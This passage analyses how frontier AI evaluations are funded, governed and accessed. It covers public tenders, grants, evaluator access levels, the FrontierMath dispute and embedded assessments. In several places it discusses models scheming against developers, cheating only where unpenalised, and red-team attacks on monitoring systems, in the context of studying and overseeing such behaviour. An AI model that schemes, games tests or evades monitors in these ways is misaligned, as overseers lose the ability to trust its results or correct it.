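SecureBio (2026) plans to supply ready-made tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and to build new ones for threats that existing tests miss. It will also measure how well experts do on them. The Virology Capabilities Test lets the AI Office start sooner, but Claude Mythos 5.1 has already scored more than twice the expert average on it, so the new tests matter much more.

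The notice says that new tools will be "private to the Commission". This makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, but outsiders can't check the answer key, and other governments may have to pay for similar tests. The Commission could reduce this problem by sharing the tests with a few other public institutes but not with developers.

Bids were due on 25 August 2025, and FAR.AI announced its win on 2 February 2026, about five months later. A delay that long was probably hard to avoid in a public tender, but some tests have stopped being informative in less time.

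### American contracts and budgets

In the United States, the main public buyer of AI tests is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI has signed agreements for biological and chemical tests with at least two companies or nonprofits. The headline sums are easy to misread.

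Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* describes an August 2025 basic ordering agreement with SecureBio that has a ceiling of $3 million. Such an agreement sets terms for future purchases without committing the government to buy anything. The record lists one order, from October 2025, for $331,800, or 11% of the ceiling.

Signature Science (2025), a scientific consulting firm, announced a similar agreement that October, also with a $3 million ceiling. The firm offers laboratory uplift studies and has experts try to get dangerous information out of models. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* says these agreements run for a year and the government can extend them up to four times.

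Such agreements are useful when the buyer doesn't yet know which tests it will need. CAISI can order a new test when a new kind of model appears, without starting another competition. A permanent team would shorten the time it takes to build a test, but a supplier can't hire one based on orders that may never come.

CAISI's budget has hardly grown. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) says Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, including $10 million for CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI got the same amount in each of the two previous years. Other figures are higher, perhaps because they count different things. NIST's budget office gives a figure of $11 million, and the think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million, which it considers too small for CAISI's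 work.

Several proposals in 2026 would raise it:

| Proposal | Amount for CAISI |
|---|---|
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million |
| House bill H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million a year |

The request, included in *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026), would pay for work on hacking, chemical and biological threats, Chinese models and the general state of AI progress. In the same request, the administration asked Congress to cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million, so CAISI would grow while NIST shrank.

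Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored H.R. 9363, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. At a hearing in July, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that CAISI needed more money, partly because the experts it wants can earn far more at companies. Some of any increase would therefore go to salaries rather than new tests. Paying for skilled staff is still worthwhile, because CAISI needs people who can judge whether a contractor's test is any good.

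LawAI, which analyses AI law, says the Great American AI Act would also move CAISI out of NIST and put it in charge of a system of independent auditors. The Act would only authorise the $100 million, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate budget law.

As of early December, Congress had not passed the fiscal 2027 appropriations bill that covers NIST. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summarises a draft with $1.1 billion for NIST but gives no figure for CAISI. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that the government is running on stopgap funding until 11 December.

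A June 2026 bill text from the House Science Committee would let CAISI make voluntary agreements with developers for both classified and unclassified evaluations, so some results may stay secret even if the tests are funded. A legal duty on developers could also bring in money. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes a bill that would require large developers to undergo independent audits. If they had to pay the auditors themselves, this could create a steadier market for tests than yearly budgets do.

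### Anthropic's initiative

In July 2024, Anthropic invited outside organisations to propose tests it would fund, in *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*. The company said demand for good safety tests was growing faster than supply. One of its three priority areas was tests for the capability thresholds in its policy. These tests were to cover hacking, CBRN weapons, autonomy, manipulation, misalignment and other threats to national security.

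In the other two areas, Anthropic hoped to fund tens of thousands of new science questions and tasks, tools that would let experts build tests without writing code, and material for checking whether models grade answers reliably. It also wanted regular uplift trials with thousands of participants. The largest published laboratory trial had 153 participants and allowed each of them 156 hours in the lab. If 2,000 people each used that much time, they would spend 312,000 hours in total, so trials on this scale are probably practical only for much shorter tasks.

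Anthropic gave ten criteria for a good test. Several were standard, such as keeping the questions out of training data, having specialists write or check them, and comparing models with experts. Others were less obvious:

- **Volume.** Other things being equal, it preferred 1,000 or 10,000 tasks to 100, though it also valued small, high-quality sets. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, was willing to accept ten or twenty very hard tasks.
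- **Starting small.** It advised builders to write one to five tasks, run a model on them and read what it did, because this often shows that a test is too easy or measures the wrong thing.
- **Alarming results.** Ideally, a high score should convince experts that the model could cause a major incident. Anthropic admitted that when models had done well, experts had usually decided that the test wasn't enough to worry them.

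The last criterion is the hardest to meet, and Anthropic's own quick biology tests still fell short of it in 2026.

Anthropic reviewed applications as they arrived, adapted the funding to each project and offered advice from its own testers. It announced no budget or grant sizes, and it doesn't appear to have published a list of recipients. The initiative may have paid for good private tests, but in April 2026, 21 months later, Anthropic still called the supply of benchmarks for its best models a bottleneck.

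### Snorkel's open benchmarks

More is public about Open Benchmarks Grants, which Snorkel AI, a company that sells training data and tests to AI developers, launched in February 2026. Snorkel AI (2026) committed $3 million to open-source datasets, benchmarks and research on evaluation, and received hundreds of applications. Besides money, the chosen teams get help from experts and engineers. In July it named the first projects:

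| Project | What it tests or provides |
|---|---|
| Frontier-Bench | Harder and more varied tasks to succeed Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional jobs in 55 sub-industries |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 long jobs using websites and desktop programs |
| Continual Learning Bench | Whether agents improve over a series of related tasks |
| SlopCode Bench | How code gets worse as an agent keeps changing it |
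| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work through a computer's command line, with 28 tasks corrected |
| Terminal-Bench Science (in development) | Computing work in several sciences |

The repairs to Terminal-Bench are an especially good use of money, although funders usually prefer something new. SWE-bench Verified showed that a popular benchmark can stay in use for a long time with a faulty answer key. The new version of Terminal-Bench includes continuous checks, so its maintainers should find mistakes sooner.

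Snorkel's $3 million fund is small next to the projects it supports, such as Agents' Last Exam. More than 300 experts have helped write or check over 1,500 tasks for that benchmark, and the team wants 5,000. Even the entire fund would provide only $600 for each of those 5,000 tasks. That might pay a specialist for a few hours, so tasks based on long professional jobs must depend on other funding or on people working for little pay.

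These projects mainly test work that companies want agents to do, which Snorkel's customers have an interest in measuring, rather than catastrophic danger. The results can still help safety teams, because an agent that can do long computing jobs unaided may be closer to doing harmful ones. Publishing the tasks lets other researchers find mistakes, which they can't do with the Commission's private tools, but it also makes it easier to train models on the questions.

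### How far the money goes

The earlier example of a hard test suite, with 50 tasks of 32 hours each, would cost about $2 million to build. The table compares each programme's funding with that cost, using exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro.

| Money | Approximate value | Number of $2 million test suites |
|---|---|---|
| UK bounty for one task, top of the usual range | $19,500 | 0.01 |
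| Largest Challenge Fund grant | $260,000 | 0.13 |
| CAISI's order from SecureBio | $331,800 | 0.17 |
| Snorkel's whole programme | $3 million | 1.5 |
| UK contract for hacking and autonomy | $6.5 million | 3.3 |
| CAISI's budget for a year | $10 million | 5 |
| European tender, all six lots | $10.4 million | 5.2 |
| Open Philanthropy's 2023 benchmark grants | $25 million | 12.5 |

This comparison overstates what most of the funders can buy, because they also have to pay for other things. CAISI could buy five suites a year only if it spent nothing on staff. The European money has to cover five dangers for about three years, along with workshops, briefings and software.

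The bigger problem is replacing tests as models improve. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every six months, a suite of 64-hour tasks costs roughly $290,000 for each month it stays informative. Covering one danger in this way for three years would cost

36 × $290,000 ≈ $10.4 million

which is the value of the whole European tender. With a doubling every four months, the cost would be about $19 million. Tests of biology have different costs, and a funder can save money by reusing test environments, so these figures show the scale rather than a proper budget. They do suggest that the tender can't keep hard new tests running for all five dangers. Obernolte's $100 million a year could, even if half of it went on staff and other work.

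The existing money is also spread unevenly. Open Philanthropy, CAISI and the European Commission have all funded tests related to biological and chemical weapons. Tests of hacking received the largest share of the traceable grants from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call, as well as a European lot and part of the British contract. Britain has paid for tests of autonomy through its bounty and that contract.

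Tests for manipulation get much less money. The Commission gave manipulation a separate lot in its tender and Anthropic put it on its list, but it was not a priority in either of Open Philanthropy's calls or in CAISI's budget request. It is also hard to test. Anthropic pointed out that a test builder has to explain how a persuasive model would lead to more harm than people already cause, then separate the model's contribution from everything else. Radiological and nuclear weapons also have little dedicated money, since funders usually group them with biology and chemistry, and the two American agreements cover only biology and chemistry.

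The most surprising gap in public funding is tests of how well AI can do AI research. Open Philanthropy put that ability first in 2025, and Anthropic has a threshold for it, but none of the European lots is named for it and the American request doesn't mention it. The European work on loss of control and the British work on autonomy may cover some of it. Otherwise, governments depend mostly on philanthropies and developers for evidence about how fast AI is speeding up its own development.

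Bounties are a sensible way to buy many small tasks, and grants suit research whose results nobody can specify in advance. A long contract with a standing team is better for tests that a government needs to keep secret and renew, provided the contract guarantees enough work to keep the team together.

| Form of funding | Who chooses what to measure | When the builder gets paid | Who bears the risk of failure | Who owns and may publish the result |
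|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty (UK institute) | The institute sets the subject, and builders propose tasks | £2,000 for computing after the first stage, the rest on acceptance | Mostly the builder | The institute buys or licenses scaffolds, and separate terms cover tests |
| Government grant (Challenge Fund) | The institute sets priorities, and researchers propose projects | Normally at the end, after the institute approves a report | Mostly the researchers' institution until then | The grant agreement sets the terms |
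| Tender (European Commission) | The Commission chooses the dangers, and contractors help define threats and thresholds | Under a contract lasting about three years | The contractor if it can't deliver, the Commission if tests go out of date | New tools are private to the Commission |
| Ordering agreement (CAISI) | CAISI, one order at a time | Under each order | The contractor if no orders come, CAISI if a test it ordered proves uninformative | The contract sets the terms |
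| Company initiative (Anthropic) | Anthropic sets priorities, and outsiders propose tests | Varies by project | Varies by project | No general rule announced |
| Company grants (Snorkel) | Teams propose projects, and Snorkel selects them | Money and practical help for selected projects | Mostly Snorkel for the support it provides | Open source, so anyone can use and check the work |

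## Who gets access to the model and who controls the test

A grant can pay for a test's tasks, human baselines and computing, but only the developer can let outsiders run the test on a new model before release. The developer also decides which version of the model they get, how long they have and often what they may publish. Even an excellent, fully funded test may therefore not produce independent evidence.

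The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show how much control a developer can keep. Outside testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and both the contract terms and anything an unreleased model produced were confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect secrets and catch factual errors. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular all published reports on its models after such reviews, but readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had blocked other reports.

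### What each level of access shows

Most outside evaluators send prompts to a model on the developer's computers and get its answers. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for research on which conclusions require more access than that, and what security risks the extra access creates.

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | Security cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What ordinary users can get from the model | Very low, since anyone can use it |
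| Version without refusals | Whether the model has a dangerous ability that its safeguards hide | A stolen login would give a criminal the unprotected model |
| Fine-tuning | What the model could do after further training, including some abilities it holds back | The evaluator may create a more dangerous model |
| Internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it works) | Clues to what the model is doing that its answers don't reveal | Competitors could learn about its design |
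| Weights | Everything above, without asking the developer to allow each experiment | A thief could keep and modify the model forever |
| Company records | How the developer trained the model and whether its safeguards work in practice | Trade secrets and details of weak defences could leak |

More access doesn't help evaluators much if they lack the equipment to use it. OpenAI planned to publish the weights of its gpt-oss model, so it fine-tuned the model itself to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. It then gave outside experts the test records, asked them to review the method, and changed the final version of the experiment in response to their comments. A review like this can catch a bad method, but the reviewers still depend on the developer to show them all the results.

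Company records become more important if a model might deceive its testers. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* includes an argument that testing the finished model won't be enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Apollo wants outsiders to examine earlier versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and the developer's response to warning signs. Training records can help evaluators tell whether a model that never cheats in the final tests has become honest or has learned to cheat only where nobody penalises it.

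Evaluators can also be hacked. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. The theft could have been much more serious if the stolen key had given access to a model version that does not refuse requests.

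Evaluators don't need permission to test a model whose weights are public. METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Evaluators have to negotiate access to the strongest closed models.

### FrontierMath

A developer can also have too much access to the test. Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, and the next month OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 25% on it. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but only later explained that OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions.

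*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. There were more than 60 of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most apparently believed that only Epoch AI would use them.

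Epoch AI responded with *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which gives these terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- It gets all the problems, and all the solutions except those to a holdout set of 50.
- Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems.
- Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

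The agreement did allow Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have done so more systematically. Co-founder Tamay Besiroglu said it should have refused any deal that withheld information from contributors. He also said that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

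A developer that promises not to train on a test can still use it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose ten versions can each solve 20% of the kind of problems on the test, and chance affects their scores independently. On a 300-problem test, the best of the ten would score nearly 24% on average. That gain is far too small to explain a jump from 2% to 25%.

The holdout was a sensible remedy, but Epoch AI was still finishing it when it published the terms, so Epoch couldn't yet use it to check the o3 result. The holdout is also small, at 50 problems. If a model scores 25% on the other 250, its holdout score has to be about 13 points lower before the difference is statistically significant, so the holdout can expose heavy memorisation but could easily miss a mild case. OpenAI also has the questions, so it could in principle pay someone to solve them.

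FrontierMath has since grown to 300 problems in its first three tiers and 50 exceptionally difficult ones in a fourth, according to Our World in Data. Only 12 problems are public. Epoch AI has promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part. It says it approached several funders before it partnered with OpenAI, so it might not have been able to build the benchmark at this scale without a company's money. But OpenAI could have funded the benchmark without getting the answers.

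### Testing a model without handing it over

Open Philanthropy hoped that cryptography could eventually remove some of these conflicts. A developer would prove a claim about its model, or prove that it had run an outsider's test properly, without giving the outsider the weights.

One way to do this is with a secure enclave, a part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The developer loads the model and the evaluator loads the questions, both encrypted. The chip runs the test, releases only the agreed output, such as a score, and signs a record of what it ran. Both sides have to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody finds a flaw in the enclave.

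A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a sealed chip. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which doesn't reveal them but would no longer match if they changed. The developer then runs the test and returns the answers with a proof that the fingerprinted model produced them. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights. But the developer sees the questions, and producing the proof takes much more computing than running the model. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, could hide the questions too, but it also takes a lot of computing.

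By the time of the 2025 call, the nonprofit OpenMined had built a proof of concept for testing models in enclaves. Other researchers had designed zero-knowledge protocols for model evaluations, including a system for language models. These showed the idea can work, but Open Philanthropy thought using it on the strongest models would take significant breakthroughs. It listed the cost and the hardware needed for models with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) as open questions. Enclaves are probably the closest to practical use, because the chip can run the model without proving every step.

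Spot checks might reduce the cost of proofs. Suppose a developer commits to the results of 100,000 test runs, and the evaluator then picks 300 at random for it to prove. If 1% of the results were false, the chance of missing all of them would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

This works well for an average score but badly if the developer wants to hide one alarming success, because the evaluator would have only a 0.3% chance of picking that run.

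Tests of agents are harder to verify because agents use websites and programs outside the model. Even a perfect proof would show only how a particular model scored with a particular set-up. If the developer used a poor scaffold, the proof would confirm a misleadingly low score.

### METR at Anthropic

By late 2026 the leading developers had begun letting evaluators into their offices, which doesn't require new cryptography. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that this can also be safer than remote access because the sensitive material stays on the developer's premises.

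The first trials were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one person to examine OpenAI's monitoring. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it removed.

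In September the heads of both companies promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may share information with them much as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The evaluators do not get access to customer data, legally protected material or the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work with its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share it when an assessment really needs it.

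Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed.

Other evaluators get less access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a lowest tier for narrow investigations, in which evaluators need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review. For now, SecureBio needs approval to publish its findings, even though the public has few other ways to check the company's biological conclusions.

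METR published its first reports under the new terms on 5 November, including its estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Despite Anthropic's heavy redactions, METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote an October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto it entirely, but Anthropic redacted nothing. They had relied only on the company's internal Risk Report. Evaluators with deeper access may write better-founded reports, but they also see more trade secrets, which may make their reports harder for readers to check.

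### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organisations get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the work.

| Assessor | Task | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
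| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | Covers only that run at first |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

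Apollo's task is the most clearly defined. Its team of six has four months to examine four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that tough tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. One clear attempt would disprove the third claim, but finding none would be weaker evidence because OpenAI selects the material that Apollo sees. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

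Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI had to approve each Transluce staff member involved, and they have six weeks from early December. They can read models' raw reasoning and many records of past tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

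Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage someone with bad news. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

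In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the work itself, but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The published plans mainly concern whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice. They include no new tests of whether models can build weapons or break into networks, so they do little to fill the shortage of hard capability tests.

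### Who pays and who chooses

An evaluator that needs a developer's money or goodwill has a reason to be gentle. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI control so much of what the assessors examine or set different terms for each one. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

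Evaluators have tried to limit financial conflicts of interest. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Apollo Research excludes people with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the results.

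These rules help, but evaluators still depend on developers for access. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will probably still need OpenAI's agreement for the next stage while it writes up its first findings. METR is in a similar position with a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on a developer financially or operationally, but no evaluator can do this work without the developer's cooperation.

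METR publicly questioned Anthropic's August verdict on its AI research threshold, which is some evidence that evaluators can still disagree with the companies that give them access. But the two agreed about the overall risk, so the case doesn't show what would happen if METR recommended stopping a valuable model.

Readers can judge an evaluation better if they know the conditions under which it was done. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that reports state who the evaluators are, what they could access, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the results. Transluce has promised to document the conditions of its evaluations using a similar standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

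In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra worries that relying on private judgement will prevent the field from developing such standards. This is a good reason to publish as much evidence as possible. But some evidence would help criminals or competitors, and in those cases an informed outsider's opinion is better than the developer's alone.

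Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators would get the same access as employees doing similar work, and the developer would have to explain any refusal. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board and eventually to a government body. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to this proposal than OpenAI's short pilots are.

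Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave. SB 315, an Illinois bill that Charnock and colleagues cite, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with it. That would stop a developer from avoiding outside scrutiny altogether, but the developer would still choose the auditor.
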